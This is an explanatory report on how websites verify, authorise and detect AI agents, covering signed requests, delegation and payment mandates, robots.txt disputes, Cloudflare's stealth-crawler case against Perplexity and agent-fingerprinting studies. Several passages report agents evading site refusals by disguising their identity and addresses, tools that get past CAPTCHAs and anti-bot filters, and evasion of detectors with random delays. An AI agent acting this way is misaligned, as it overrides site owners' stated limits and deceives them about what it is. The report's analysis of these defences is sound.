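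Sites may also want to know what an agent is for. *Registry and Signature Agent card for Web bot auth* (Guerreiro, Kirazci and Meunier, 2026) proposes that each provider publish a card with details such as a contact address, the agent's purpose, how many requests to expect and which robots.txt rules it obeys. One field describes what triggers the agent. A "fetcher" acts because a user asked, and a "crawler" acts by itself. A registry is a list of addresses where sites can find these cards, and anyone could run one, even as a file in a public code repository.

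The card has much the same weakness as Android's accessibility label, because the provider fills it in. A scraper's operator would naturally choose "fetcher". The proposal's sample card describes a fetcher that collects cat pictures and lists its purpose as "tdm", apparently short for text and data mining, which is close to the combination a site would want to question. But the card ties the claim to a domain, and if the provider signs its requests, a site can compare the claim with what the agent does. Cloudflare has begun similar checks, announcing in October that it would continuously check whether Verified bots respect sites' stated preferences.

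### The gatekeeper objection

Anyone can generate a key for free, so a site learns very little when a valid signature comes from an unfamiliar address. The signature's value depends on whether the address is on a list that somebody trusts. Few site owners will compile such a list, and the rest will probably use the one that comes with their traffic filter. The website Agent Community criticises Cloudflare for this, calling its programme for turning signatures into a widely accepted pass "centralized and curated".

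Small developers have some reason to worry about getting verified. An old copy of Cloudflare's *Verified Bots Policy* required more than 1,000 requests a day across several domains, which a new agent might not reach. The policy no longer includes that rule. But Cloudflare's current *Verified bots* page tells applicants that the dashboard will not show why they were rejected and that they should ask customer support. A rejected developer can keep signing requests, but many sites will treat the agent as unknown.

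These worries dominated the working group's meeting in Montreal in November 2025. According to the minutes (IETF, 2025), Daniel Gillmor asked people to imagine a bot from Consumer Reports, an American organisation that tests products, checking what prices a shop shows to anonymous visitors. If the bot had to identify itself, the shop could show it different prices or block it. Gillmor feared that the effort might only create a "fast lane for well-resourced providers". Alissa Cooper thought commercial companies would be fine and that the group should concentrate on independent good actors with less money. She also questioned whether sites care who a bot is or use identity as a rough stand-in for how it behaves. One of the chairs acknowledged that many people at the meeting disagreed with the group's charter.

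The *DRAFT Charter* stated that the architecture "should not introduce any new 'choke points'" around the identity of bots. The version approved in October, IETF's *Web Bot Auth* (2025), has the group consider the burden on bots and sites, "taking care to avoid architectural bottlenecks". The new wording is weaker and does not address most of the problem. Any provider with a domain can publish a key without asking anyone, so the protocol itself creates no bottleneck. The bottleneck forms in the lists, and the charter excludes tracking or assigning a bot's reputation from the group's work.

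Employees of three companies wrote most of these documents. Meunier works for Cloudflare and Major for Google, and the card proposal has one author from Amazon and two from Cloudflare. All three companies check visitors for other people's sites, and Google and Amazon also run agents. That does not show bad faith, and a signing standard needs companies that will sign and check. But it means developers outside this group had more to lose from the charter's change of wording than its authors did.

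Sites already treat bots unequally without signed requests. They block bots by IP address, which favours companies that own their addresses, and Cloudflare kept a list of verified bots years before it checked signatures. Nottingham argues that separating a bot's reputation from its address would help bots that run on rented machines. A small provider could then move between cloud companies, keep its name and gradually earn sites' trust.

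Signatures probably make it easier for an agent to prove its name, but also easier for sites to refuse every agent without a well-known one. Which effect is stronger depends on whether site owners set their own rules for unfamiliar signed agents or accept the default.

### Anonymous credentials

Some of the critics have proposed a way to vet bots without naming them. Eric Rescorla told the Montreal meeting that the internet is for users and that he did not care what happened to bots. He later wrote a draft with Richard Barnes, *Anonymous Bot Authentication* (Rescorla and Barnes, 2026), which would let an agent get past a site's defences by proving that it belongs to a vetted group.

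An agent's operator would first register with an organisation called an anchor. The anchor might require proof that the operator is a real company, or a payment of $100, and would then give the agent a signed endorsement. When the agent visits a new site, it sends a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that the agent holds a valid endorsement without revealing which one. The proof also contains a code that stays the same for that endorsement, site and period of time, so the site can refuse a second attempt to redeem the endorsement in that period. If the site accepts the proof, it gives the agent a credential that takes less computation to check, which the agent can use for later requests up to a limit set by the site.

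The site would learn which anchor vetted the agent but not which agent it is, and it could not use the credential to link one visit to the next. A shop could not block the Consumer Reports bot without blocking every other agent from the same anchor. The scheme solves only part of Gillmor's problem, because the shop would still know it was dealing with a bot and could show all bots different prices from the ones people see.

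The anonymity also removes controls that sites want. A site could not keep a list of particular agents to admit or refuse, or audit what one agent did over time. Two operators could share their credentials and exceed their limits by dividing up the sites they visit. If registration were cheap, one operator could register many times. Rescorla and Barnes also concede that misuse such as credential stuffing would be harder to detect. A site could still use addresses and other technical traces, the methods that signatures were meant to improve on.

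This may be a good trade-off for reading public pages, where a site's operator mostly cares about the number of requests. It suits grocery orders poorly, because a shop that receives unwanted orders for four hundred tins needs to know which provider to call, and an anonymous credential would identify only the anchor.

The scheme would still have gatekeepers. It works best with a small number of anchors, because an agent can't collect endorsements from hundreds of them, and because many anchors with different rules make each agent easier to recognise. A large content delivery network could act as an anchor and refuse to register an agent. But it could not secretly withdraw one registered agent's access to one site, as a company that keeps a list of names can.

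The two designs have competed within the working group, which gave each of them forty minutes on its July 2026 agenda (IETF, 2026) and adopted the signature draft six weeks later. Rescorla and Barnes describe their design as early work that has not had much security analysis. They also hope to reuse methods from a related effort for browsers, which would let people show a site that their visit is welcome without revealing who they are. Cloudflare supports anonymous proofs of this kind but has warned that once sites can check them, "what gets proven can expand" (quoted in PC Gamer's *'Increasingly the distinction between bots and humans is moot'*). The magazine gives the example of requiring a Google account to get a proof.

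## Proof that a person authorised the agent

A signed request can show which provider runs an agent, but not that any of the provider's customers asked for the request. The provider might be collecting pages for itself, or its model might have misread an instruction. A customer may also have asked for something else. For example, a person who tells an agent to compare shoe prices has not told it to buy shoes. To confirm that a customer authorised an order, a shop needs evidence that comes from the customer and covers that order.

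### How a delegation credential works

Most proposals for a delegation credential build on OAuth 2.0, the standard that lets a calendar app read a person's airline bookings without learning the airline password. For a grocery agent, it would work roughly like this:

1. The agent sends the user to a page on the shop's own site. The user signs in there, so the agent never handles the password.
2. The page lists the permissions the agent wants (its "scope"), such as filling the cart but not changing the delivery address, and says when they end. The user agrees or refuses.
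3. The shop issues a token, a string of characters that stands for this permission.
4. The agent sends the token with each request. The shop checks that the token is genuine and in date, and that its scope covers the request.
5. The user can cancel the permission in the shop's settings without changing the password.

A shop that looks up every token in its own records can end an agent's access immediately. If it only checks the token's signature, the agent keeps its access until the token expires, so such tokens usually last for minutes or hours.

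In this arrangement, the shop, or a sign-in service it trusts, issues the token after the user agrees. The user signs nothing, so the shop later relies on its own record of the consent. The shop also has to build the consent page and decide which agents may send users to it. Amazon, for example, could refuse to give Comet a token, just as it refuses Comet entry.

Partly for this reason, many agents, including Comet, use the user's own login or open session instead. The agent can then do anything the user can do on the site, and the site has no end date on record for the agent's access. To stop the agent through the site, the user usually has to end their own session too.

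The site also cannot adjust for the agent's weaknesses if it has no information about them. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an AI assistant that logs in to a medical portal with a doctor's credentials. The portal gives it every record, including a video assessment that the text-only agent cannot process, and the agent makes a recommendation without it. If the portal had been told about this limitation, it could have asked for a person to review the video.

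OAuth was designed for ordinary apps and fits agents poorly. According to *AI Identity* (2026), a survey of identity standards for agents, developers who use it unmodified either replay the user's token, which makes the agent look like the user, or give the agent a broad key that never expires. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) lists an internet draft that would adapt OAuth so that the token records both the user and the agent acting on their behalf. Kumar (2026), in *Delegated Agent Authorization Protocol (DAAP)*, adds an online check of whether the user has revoked the grant. Both are still drafts, so a shop that wants to use OAuth for agents today has to fill the gaps itself.

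### California's authorized agent

California's privacy regulations have dealt with a similar problem for years. They let a person use an "authorized agent" to ask a business for the data it holds about them, or to have that data corrected or deleted. The regulations define this agent as a person or business entity that the consumer has authorised to act on their behalf, so a company running a piece of software could qualify but the software itself could not. The definition depends entirely on the relationship between the consumer and the agent, and does not mention technology.

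The business may ask the agent for proof that the consumer gave it signed permission, and an electronic signature that meets the state's version of UETA is enough. The business may also require the consumer to deal with it directly, either to verify their identity or to confirm that they gave the permission. A power of attorney removes the need for these steps, but the business can't insist on one. A request to stop selling someone's data needs no identity check, though the business may refuse it if the agent can't produce the signed permission.

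Direct confirmation from the consumer is the most useful part for AI agents because it does not go through the agent, whose authority is in doubt. It has become weaker now that people let agents read and answer their email, because the agent may click the confirmation link that a business sends to the consumer.

The regulations also bar an authorized agent from using the consumer's information for anything except fulfilling the request, verifying identity or preventing fraud. None of the technical designs can enforce this rule, because a token controls what an agent can collect but not what its provider does with the data afterwards.

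### A token that the user signs

South and colleagues proposed a credential that a shop could check without having issued it. The user signs in to an OpenID provider, a service such as Google that confirms a person's identity to other sites, and registers the agent there. The shop then receives three linked tokens:

- The user's ID token, which the OpenID provider signs, says who the user is. Everyday "sign in with" buttons already use these.
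- The agent-ID token identifies the agent and can describe its abilities and limits.
- The delegation token, which the user signs, says what the agent may do. It contains fingerprints of the other two tokens, so nobody can attach it to another person or agent. It should also give an end date or an address where the shop can check for revocation.

A shop that trusts the OpenID provider can verify that a particular person gave a particular agent specific permissions, without an arrangement with the agent's developer. People do not normally have a signing key to hand, so in practice the design depends on a phone or wallet app that stores one.

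Writing an agent's permissions is harder than signing them. South and colleagues think plain-language instructions alone are too ambiguous to enforce, and prefer explicit lists of the data and services an agent may use. A model can draft the list from what the user says, and the user then approves it. However, the model may mistranslate the request and the user may not notice. People also stop reading approval screens when they see too many.

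The proposal seems to have remained a research design. The payment schemes, however, have a similar structure.

### The payment schemes

Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) in September 2025 and later donated it to the FIDO Alliance, the industry body behind passkeys, whose working groups are now turning version 0.2 into a standard. AP2 uses signed records called mandates. A checkout mandate sets out what the agent may buy, and the shop checks it. A payment mandate sets out how the agent may pay, and goes to the company that supplies the payment credential (for example, the user's wallet), the card network and the shop's payment processor.

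Under AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, if the user is present, they approve the finished cart. Otherwise, they sign an "open" mandate that sets conditions and names the agent's public key. When the agent finds a cart that meets the conditions, it signs a "closed" mandate for it with the matching private key. The protocol requires the approval screen to run on ordinary code, with no language model, because the agent may be the attacker. The shop signs the cart, and the closed mandate includes a fingerprint of it, so an agent cannot get approval for one cart and submit another.

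AP2's *Agent Authorization* lets the parties choose between two models, which differ in who signs for the user. Under the "user credential" model, an outside issuer has already given the user a credential, and the user's key signs the mandate. Under the "trusted agent provider" model, the agent's own provider signs after showing the user an approval screen. This second model is simpler to launch, but the shop has to trust the provider, because a mandate signed without the user's agreement would look the same as a genuine one.

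Visa's scheme mainly proves which agent is calling. Visa vets agents before they join, according to VentureBeat, and each approved agent gets a signing key. The agent signs its requests using Web Bot Auth. Lohe and Allen's *Securing agentic commerce* explains that it also adds a nonce and a tag showing whether it is browsing or paying. Visa's *Trusted Agent Protocol* (2025) says this lets the merchant verify that the agent "has the user's permission to act". The signature alone can't prove that, because it comes from the agent and not the user. The payment itself provides stronger evidence. Visa's *Security and Trust* describes payment tokens that work for only one agent, and passkeys that let the user approve a payment with a fingerprint or face scan.

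Mastercard's Agent Pay uses the same kind of signed request and its own directory of registered agents. Mastercard's *Verifiable Intent (VI)* (2026) sets out a format for proving that the user authorised the agent, using three linked layers of signatures. First, the card issuer or another credential provider signs a record, valid for about a year, that ties the user to a key on the user's device. The device then signs the user's instructions, which are valid for about 15 minutes if the user approved a finished cart and for one to 30 days if the agent is to shop alone. If the agent shops alone, it also signs the final purchase, and that signature is valid for about five minutes.

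Version 0.1 of the format was still a draft in the spring. Mobile ID World's *Mastercard and Google Put Passkeys at the Heart of AI Payments* reported plans to build it into Agent Pay. Mastercard's *Preparing for Agentic Commerce*, a guide for merchants, describes three levels of readiness. A shop can reach the basic level by making sure agents can find products and complete a checkout. Checking the agent's signature belongs to the middle level, and checking the three layers belongs to the most advanced. So a shop at the basic level can invite agents to buy without checking that a person authorised them.

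| Design | Who signs what | What a merchant can verify | State in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OAuth | The shop or its sign-in service issues the token | The user consented on a page the shop trusts, within a scope and time | In wide use for apps; agent versions are drafts |
| South and colleagues | The OpenID provider signs the user's identity; the user signs the delegation | Which person authorised which agent, and for what | Research proposal |
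| AP2 | The user or the agent's provider signs the mandate; the agent signs the purchase if it shops alone | The items and shop fit the mandate, and the cart is unchanged | Version 0.2, with the FIDO Alliance |
| Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol | The agent signs each request | Visa approved the agent; it says it is browsing or paying | Visa's *Getting started with Trusted Agent Protocol* offers it to merchants and developers |
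| Mastercard's Agent Pay | The agent signs requests; with Verifiable Intent, the credential provider and the user's device also sign | Mastercard registered the agent; with Verifiable Intent, the user's limits too | Open to merchants; Verifiable Intent last seen as draft 0.1 |

### A mandate for shoes under $100

In one of AP2's examples, a user wants to buy a pair of shoes when the price drops below $100. Suppose the shoes cost $120 today. The agent repeats the request back to the user, who approves it with a fingerprint. The open checkout mandate allows one pair of this exact product from either of two named shops. The open payment mandate allows up to $99.99 on one card. The limit is not $100.00 because AP2's *Payment Mandate* counts the maximum as allowed, and the user asked for a price below $100.

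**A valid purchase.** A week later, one shop cuts the price to $94 with free delivery. The agent fills a cart, and the shop signs it. The agent signs the closed mandates and sends the payment mandates to the user's wallet. The wallet checks the user's signature, the agent's key, the date, the shop and the amount, then releases a payment token for this purchase. The shop checks that the product and the shop are on the user's list and that the cart has not changed. It then takes the payment, and the agent receives signed receipts.

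If delivery costs $8, the total is $102, which is over the limit, and the wallet won't release the token. The shop might not know why, because the price limit is in the payment mandate and the shop only needs the checkout mandate. Keeping the limit from the shop helps the user, since a shop that knew it could raise its price to $99.99. If the agent instead orders two pairs at $45 each, the total is within the limit, but the shop should refuse the order because the user allowed only one pair.

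Two separate orders of one pair at $94 are harder to stop, because each order fits the mandate. AP2 forbids the agent to present the mandate again unless the first attempt failed, but a faulty or dishonest agent might do so anyway. A wallet that keeps a record of the mandates it has honoured would catch the second order. AP2 also has a budget limit for repeat purchases, which requires the checking party to add up what the agent has already spent.

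A mandate stays valid if the agent is hijacked, and it can also be valid for the wrong product. If the user asked for red shoes in size 9 and the agent chose the product code for size 8, every check would pass unless the user noticed the mistake on the approval screen. In Mastercard's format, size and colour are included only for information, while machines enforce limits such as the amount and the shop.

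Suppose the shopping agent hires a second agent that specialises in finding discounts, and the second agent finds the shoes for $89 and tries to buy them. Its signature fails verification because the user's mandate names the first agent's key. The first agent could share its private key, but then nobody could tell the two apart, and the second agent could use every other mandate tied to that key. It is safer for the second agent to report the price and the first to buy the shoes.

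Some tasks will require the second agent to act by itself. The first agent would then have to sign a narrower mandate, perhaps for one shop and at most $90. The AP2 specification describes this as possible but leaves it out of the current version. *AI Identity* found no production-ready standard that lets every site along such a chain of delegation trace the authority back to the original person. *OpenID Connect for Agents (OIDC-A) 1.0* (Nagabhushanaradhya, 2025) proposes a way to validate these chains. South and colleagues suggest that the second agent restate its limits in a structured form for the user or the first agent to approve.

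Checking mandates may also protect the shop legally. South and colleagues note that under UETA, if two parties have agreed on a security procedure and one of them skips it, the other may be able to avoid the effect of an error that the procedure would have caught. By that reasoning, a shop that had agreed to check mandates but didn't check this one might have to take back the second pair of shoes.

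### Paid and recruited consent

A scraper's operator can ask real people to sign, so it does not have to forge their authorisation. BrandTotal, which Meta sued over its browser extension, gave gift cards to people who installed the extension. In the Cambridge Analytica affair, an academic paid people to take a personality quiz through a Facebook app. About 300,000 people installed the app and agreed to share their data. Facebook later estimated that this exposed the data of up to 87 million people, mostly friends of those who had agreed, because its rules at the time let an app collect friends' data too.

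Recruited delegations pass a signature check because real users signed in and consented. Paying users for consent is not always improper, since researchers also pay volunteers to share what a platform shows them. A rule against paid consent would be hard to enforce and would stop some of that research, so platforms are better off limiting how much access each consent grants.

The Facebook case shows why a delegation should cover only the user's own account and data. Under that rule, the 300,000 paid users would have given access only to their own data.

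Public pages need a limit on volume. Suppose a scraper wants to copy all 50,000 of a shop's product pages every day. If each delegation allows 100 pages a day, the scraper needs 500 recruits, who cost $1,500 a month at $3 each. Cutting the limit to 20 pages raises this to 2,500 recruits and $7,500 a month, which may be more than the price data is worth to the scraper. The lower limit would also annoy an honest user who wants an agent to compare forty pairs of shoes.

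Tying each delegation to an errand works better. An agent with permission to find running shoes has no reason to open pages about kettles, so the scraper would need recruits to approve errands covering the whole shop. If each errand allowed 20 pages and needed a new fingerprint approval, copying the shop daily would take 2,500 approvals a day. The looser scheme needed only one approval from each of 500 people. Honest users would hardly notice the extra step, because they would approve an errand only when they had one.

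These limits fail if one operator can invent users, and opening 2,500 accounts may be much easier than recruiting 2,500 people. South and colleagues suggest combining delegation with personhood credentials, which show that an account belongs to a real and distinct person without naming them. That would stop invented users, but not real people who are paid to authorise an agent. A shop could also cap what one person may delegate across all agents, but it would then have to recognise the same person each time.

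### The privacy cost

Someone who browses a shop without logging in tells it little. If the same person sends an agent with proof of who authorised it, the shop may learn their name or email address before they have decided to buy anything. Visa's protocol lets agents pass on email addresses, phone numbers, loyalty numbers and a reference to the person's card, if the person consents. This speeds up checkout and helps the shop recognise regular customers. It also lets the shop connect visits that would otherwise look unrelated.

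In an OpenID design, the sign-in provider takes part in each login, so it could build a record of every site a person's agents visit. South and colleagues describe this as a potential single point of surveillance. The provider can give each site a different pseudonym for the same user, which keeps sites from matching their records, but the provider can still record every site. Credentials kept in the user's wallet avoid this tracking because the site can check the issuer's signature without contacting the issuer. However, developers would have to rebuild features such as revocation that OpenID already supports well.

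AP2 and Mastercard's format use selective disclosure, which lets the holder of a signed record reveal some entries and hide the rest. In the shoe example, the shop would see its own name on the list of allowed shops but not its competitor's. The card network would receive a fingerprint of the cart instead of the cart itself. Someone could still work out the contents by computing fingerprints for many likely carts and looking for a match, so AP2 requires shops to sign carts with a method that includes a random element.

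Hiding entries in a mandate doesn't make the user anonymous, because the mandate still needs a signature that traces back to some key. If that key is long-lived, shops can use it to track its owner, as they could with signed requests. This tracking matters little for a purchase, where the shop needs a payment and usually an address anyway. It would matter much more if sites started to demand a delegation credential before an agent may read a public page, since a person with an ordinary browser can read that page without identifying themselves.

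## Telling an assistant from a scraper by its behaviour

Most agents that open a public page carry no proof of who sent them. Without that proof, a site that wants to serve people's assistants and refuse scrapers has to rely on what operators say their software is for and on how the software behaves.

### Declared purposes and robots.txt

The large AI companies divide their bots by purpose. Training crawlers collect text for building models, search crawlers build an index for a chatbot to search, and fetchers open a page when a user asks about it. OpenAI runs GPTBot for training, OAI-SearchBot for search and ChatGPT-User for users' requests. Akamai's *AI Pulse Circadian Rhythms Reveal AI Bot Behavior* lists an equivalent set for Anthropic and puts agents that complete whole tasks in a separate class.

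Separate crawler names let a site owner set separate rules in robots.txt. A newspaper can allow OAI-SearchBot, so that its articles appear in ChatGPT's search answers, and refuse GPTBot, OpenAI's training crawler.

Bot operators can ignore robots.txt, and they disagree about whether it covers fetchers that act on a user's request. OpenAI says that robots.txt rules "may not apply" to ChatGPT-User because a user starts each action. Perplexity says that Perplexity-User "generally ignores" the file for the same reason, according to documentation quoted in rya-sge's *AI Crawler bots (Claude, ChatGPT, Google)* (2025). Anthropic says that all three of its bots obey it, according to Search Engine Journal.

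Supporters of the exemption compare a fetcher to a browser. Firefox does not check robots.txt when a person types in an address, and a person who asks ChatGPT to open the same page is making much the same choice. A site owner can reply that the reader in Firefox sees the adverts and may subscribe, while the ChatGPT user may read only a summary. The owner also cannot see the question that supposedly prompted the visit, so a scraper's operator can claim the exemption as easily as OpenAI can. Search Engine Journal reports that TollBit, which helps publishers charge AI companies for access, counts every request for a forbidden page as a bypass, whatever the operator says.

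Operators can also change whether an agent follows robots.txt. OpenAI's documentation used to list ChatGPT-User among the bots that robots.txt governs, but the company removed it from that list in December 2025, according to PPC Land's *OpenAI revises ChatGPT crawler documentation with significant policy changes*. Sites that had relied on the file to keep ChatGPT-User out lost that control.

Traffic records partly support the purposes that operators declare for their bots. Cloudflare found that requests from ChatGPT-User and Perplexity-User rose and fell with the time of day in July 2025, as one would expect if people were asking the questions. But a daily pattern across millions of requests does not show that a user asked for any particular one, and a scraper's operator can easily schedule its requests for the daytime. Many operators also declare no purpose. Akamai's *AI Pulse How AI Bots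 Surface Your Content* reports that scrapers that hide their identity generate nearly three times as much traffic as AI bots.

### The dispute between Cloudflare and Perplexity

In August 2025 Cloudflare accused Perplexity of disguising its crawler when sites refused it. *Perplexity is using stealth, undeclared crawlers to evade website no-crawl directives*, by Corral, Singhal and colleagues, describes complaints from customers who had disallowed Perplexity in robots.txt and blocked both of its declared bots, but found that it could still reach their content.

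The engineers bought several new domains that no search engine had indexed. They put a robots.txt file on each that forbade all bots, added firewall rules against Perplexity's declared bots, and asked Perplexity questions about the sites. Perplexity's answers contained details from the pages. After a site blocked the declared bots, the engineers saw requests from a visitor whose user-agent string identified it as Chrome on a Mac. The visitor used IP addresses outside Perplexity's published range and switched addresses and networks when a site refused it.

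Corral and colleagues counted 20 to 25 million requests a day to Cloudflare's customers from Perplexity's declared bot and 3 to 6 million from its disguised one, over tens of thousands of domains. They say they recognised the disguised traffic using machine learning and network signals. When Cloudflare managed to block it, Perplexity answered from other websites and in less detail. Cloudflare removed Perplexity from its list of verified bots and gave all its customers a rule against the disguised crawler.

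The engineers ran the same test on ChatGPT. ChatGPT-User fetched robots.txt, which disallowed it, and stopped. When they lifted that restriction and showed it a block page instead, it stopped again, and no other bot followed. The robots.txt result is now out of date, because OpenAI no longer promises that ChatGPT-User will obey the file.

Perplexity replied the next day in *Agents or Bots?* (2025), arguing that fetching a page for a user is not crawling, because a real person has asked a specific question and Perplexity neither stores the page nor trains on it. It pointed out that Google's user-triggered fetchers also put the user's request ahead of robots.txt. It also said that Cloudflare had mistaken other companies' traffic for Perplexity's. According to Perplexity, the 3 to 6 million requests came from Browserbase, a cloud browser company with many customers, which Perplexity used for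 fewer than 45,000 requests a day. Perplexity added that a company unable to tell an assistant from a malicious scraper should not decide which traffic is legitimate.

Cloudflare's test shows that something fetched pages for Perplexity under a different identity after the sites had refused its declared bots. The domains were new, so Perplexity could not have found the text in a search engine's index. Perplexity did not concede the point, but its reply does not really dispute it either, as Search Engine World's *Perplexity Says an Agent isn't a Bot* noted. Perplexity admits that it sometimes uses Browserbase, which would explain how the pages were fetched. The test does not support everything Cloudflare claimed, though. Cloudflare's engineers asked the questions themselves, so every fetch followed a user's request. The test therefore does not show that Perplexity copies pages nobody has asked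 about, which would make it a scraper in the usual sense.

The amount of disguised traffic that came from Perplexity remains unsettled. If Perplexity's figure is right, it accounted for at most about 1.5% of what Cloudflare attributed to it. Cloudflare did not publish its method in enough detail for an outsider to check, and Perplexity did not publish its records.

Rented browsers make this kind of mistake easy. TollBit (2025) calls these services "masked web agents" and says publishers cannot tell their visits from human ones. Browserbase's *Billions of agents, one internet* accepts that agents will have to identify themselves, but predicts they will do so only if sites stop indiscriminately punishing those that do.

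### Agents that do not announce themselves

Perplexity was one of several companies whose agents sent requests that looked like a person's. Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, examined the public documentation of 30 widely used agents. They found no evidence that 21 of them disclose by default that they are AI. Seven publish a stable user-agent string and IP address range that a site could check. Six openly use a string like Chrome's and connect from home or local addresses. Only ChatGPT Agent signed its requests at the time.

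For 16 of the 30 agents in the index, Staufer and colleagues found no clear statement on robots.txt, on CAPTCHAs (the puzzles meant to stop bots) or on how the agent reaches websites. An agent with no documented policy may still identify itself, and the researchers did not test how any of the agents behaved. The index covers products as they stood at the end of 2025. The documents show what some providers think their customers want. Browser Use, available as free software and as a cloud service, advertises that it gets past anti-bot systems and browses "like a human".

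Some agents are disguised only because of where they run, as TollBit's *State of the AI Bots* (2025) points out about Comet. Amazon, however, complains that Perplexity kept Comet's disguise on purpose.

### Fingerprints of agent software

When an agent does not identify itself, a site can look for a set of traces, called a fingerprint, that the software leaves by accident. Several studies in 2026 measured how well fingerprints work, mostly with the F1 score, which is 1 for a detector that makes no mistakes and lower for one that misses cases or raises false alarms.

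Fayolle, Laperdrix and colleagues (2026), in *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot*, set up ten copies of a test website, nine of them with some defence against bots, and recorded 1,383 visits from people, ordinary automation tools and six AI agents. A classifier that saw only the visitor's internet address scored 0.54. One that saw only the opening message of the encrypted connection, which varies with the software, scored 0.42. Using properties that a page can read from the browser raised the score to 0.93. ChatGPT Agent, for example, always reported a screen of 1280 by 960 pixels, which no other tool did. Using all the evidence together raised the score to 0.993.

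Some agents that could be recognised in the laboratory still got past the defences. OpenClaw, an open-source agent that runs on the user's computer, passed all of them, including two kinds of CAPTCHA and Cloudflare's free tools. So did Claude for Chrome, Anthropic's browser extension, with one of the two models the researchers tried. Cloudflare's free bot filter also let through simple download programs that identified themselves by name, apparently because the researchers were connecting from a university.

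Attempts to hide often made agents easier to detect. Browser Use's cloud service normally sends its visits through home internet connections across 35 networks, and almost none of its addresses looked like a data centre's. In its "stealth" mode, 98% did. Another tool's stealth mode gave websites a value for the notification permission that the standard does not allow. A developer who reads the study can fix these careless mistakes in an afternoon.

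Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria (2026), in *FP-Agent*, studied how visitors type, scroll and move the mouse. They ran seven agents 1,000 times each on three tasks (booking a flight, shopping and posting in a forum) and had 56 students do the same tasks. Every agent's pointer jumped straight to its target, whereas a person's pointer travels across the screen. Comet pasted its text all at once. Manus, an agent from Meta, typed with an average of 1.4 milliseconds between keys. A classifier using this behaviour scored 0.999, against 0.82 for browser properties alone. Cloudflare's free controls fully blocked only Manus, probably because Manus identifies itself.

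When Wang and colleagues trained the classifier on two tasks and tested it on the third, its score based on behaviour alone dropped, falling to 0.63 for flight booking. Adding browser properties kept the score above 0.93 for every task. Even with both kinds of evidence, the classifier needed about a minute of activity to perform best, while a program that only reads prices may finish within a second and never type anything.

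Other classifiers score similarly highly under the conditions they were trained in. Kang, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Agent Are You?*, ran six agents 30 times each on their own website and identified the agents, people and three ordinary crawlers with 100% accuracy. After only three requests, the F1 score was a little over 0.6. Lugoloobi, Marro and colleagues (2026), in *Known By Their Actions*, tried to tell which of 14 AI models was directing an agent, using only its clicks, scrolls, key presses and their timing. They scored up to 0.96 when every model ran inside the same agent software. When they changed the software, a classifier trained on the original software did little better than guessing.

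Lugoloobi and colleagues also tried inserting random delays between actions to evade the classifier. The delays badly weakened it, but it largely recovered once the researchers retrained it on delayed visits. To retrain a classifier this way, a site needs examples of the new behaviour and must know what produced them, which is rarely possible when software is hiding. The detector also struggled to recognise unfamiliar models. One looked so much like the familiar ones that the detector did worse than chance on three of the four sets of tasks.

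Attackers can also use fingerprints to identify which model is visiting a malicious site, then serve a prompt injection that works on that model and show harmless pages to everyone else.

All of these studies identify a visitor's software, but a shop also wants to know the visitor's purpose. One person can use Browser Use to buy shoes and another can use it to copy the shop's whole catalogue, and their browsers will report the same properties and type in the same way. Kang and colleagues could separate agents from ordinary crawlers, but a scraper's operator can also run an agent. Better clues to purpose are how many pages a visitor opens, how widely they range across the site and whether the visitor returns every day. An operator can hide these clues by spreading requests over many addresses, but has to rent more addresses to do so.

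The studies also give little evidence of how often a detector would mistake a person for an agent. The human visitors were 56 undergraduates in one study and the researchers' own two computers in another. Someone who works by keyboard because of a tremor never moves the mouse, and a password manager fills in a form all at once. Both behaviours look rather like an agent's on the measures that worked best. Microsoft Clarity counted fewer than one agent session per thousand human ones. At that rate, a detector that mistook one person in a hundred for an agent would flag more than ten people for every agent it found.

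### The effect of a falling catch rate

An invented example shows what a site loses when scrapers adapt. Suppose a shop receives 10,000 requests from software claiming to act for a user, and 2,000 of them come from scrapers. The shop's detector catches 90% of the scraper requests and wrongly flags 3% of the genuine agents' requests.

The shop admits 200 requests from scrapers and 7,760 from genuine agents, so about 2.5% of admitted requests come from scrapers. It also refuses 240 requests from genuine agents.

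The scrapers' operators then change their software, and the catch rate falls to 40%. The shop now admits 1,200 scraper requests alongside the same 7,760 genuine ones, so the scrapers' share of admitted requests rises to 13.4%. It still refuses 240 genuine requests but gets much less protection in return. Those 240 now make up 23% of its refusals, up from 12%.

The shop may not notice the change, because it has no list of the scrapers it missed. It will see fewer refusals, but that could also mean fewer scrapers are coming.

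### Attestation of the device or browser

A visitor controls the software that reports its screen size and moves its mouse, so it can fake both. Attestation is harder to fake because the device or its maker signs a statement about what is running.

In 2023, Google engineers proposed a form of device attestation for the web, called Web Environment Integrity. A page would request a verdict, which the browser would obtain from an attester, such as Google's Play service on an Android phone. The attester would check the device and sign the verdict, and the site would check the signature and decide how far to trust the visitor. Each verdict would be tied to one request so that nobody could reuse it. The engineers hoped sites could use this to detect fake engagement on social media, cheating in games and bots posing as people.

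Other browser makers, including Mozilla, Brave and Vivaldi, strongly opposed the proposal. They objected mainly that attesters would gain power over which browsers and operating systems could use the web. A new browser or a modified Android phone might work well and still get no signature. Mozilla also warned that detecting non-human traffic in this way would probably obstruct assistive technology, automated testing, web archives and search engines.

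Google's engineers had considered withholding the verdict from a small share of visits so that no site could require one. That would have protected unusual browsers, but a site that must admit visitors without a verdict cannot rely on verdicts to keep bots out. Google dropped the proposal in November 2023 and turned to a narrower tool for media embedded in Android apps.

Attestation is still used elsewhere. Fayolle and colleagues expect sites to rely more on signals such as Private Access Tokens, which let an Apple device show a site that it is genuine without revealing which device it is. On Android, an app can ask Google's Play Integrity service whether it is running unaltered on a genuine device, and whether other running software could read or control the screen, as banking trojans do.

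A test that checks only a device and its software doesn't show who is giving the instructions or why. Claude for Chrome on an ordinary laptop would probably pass, because the laptop and the browser are genuine. A scraper's operator could also pass by buying a rack of cheap phones, each of which is genuine. Meta's Muse would fail because it works from a cloud machine and has no consumer device to check. Used on its own, the test could therefore refuse a well-known assistant and admit the scraper.

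Attestation could suit cloud agents better if the provider's servers did the signing. Some server processors can sign a statement about the program they are running, and a site could compare the statement with the version the provider has published. A match would show that nobody had altered the agent, but the site would still need other evidence that a customer had sent it.

### Challenges that only a language model passes

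A CAPTCHA sets a task that is easy for people and hard for programs. A site that wants agents and not people can instead set a task that suits a language model. Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, has asked them to solve short arithmetic problems in deliberately garbled English before they post. A language model can usually read the garbled text at once, while a person takes longer and a simple script cannot read it.

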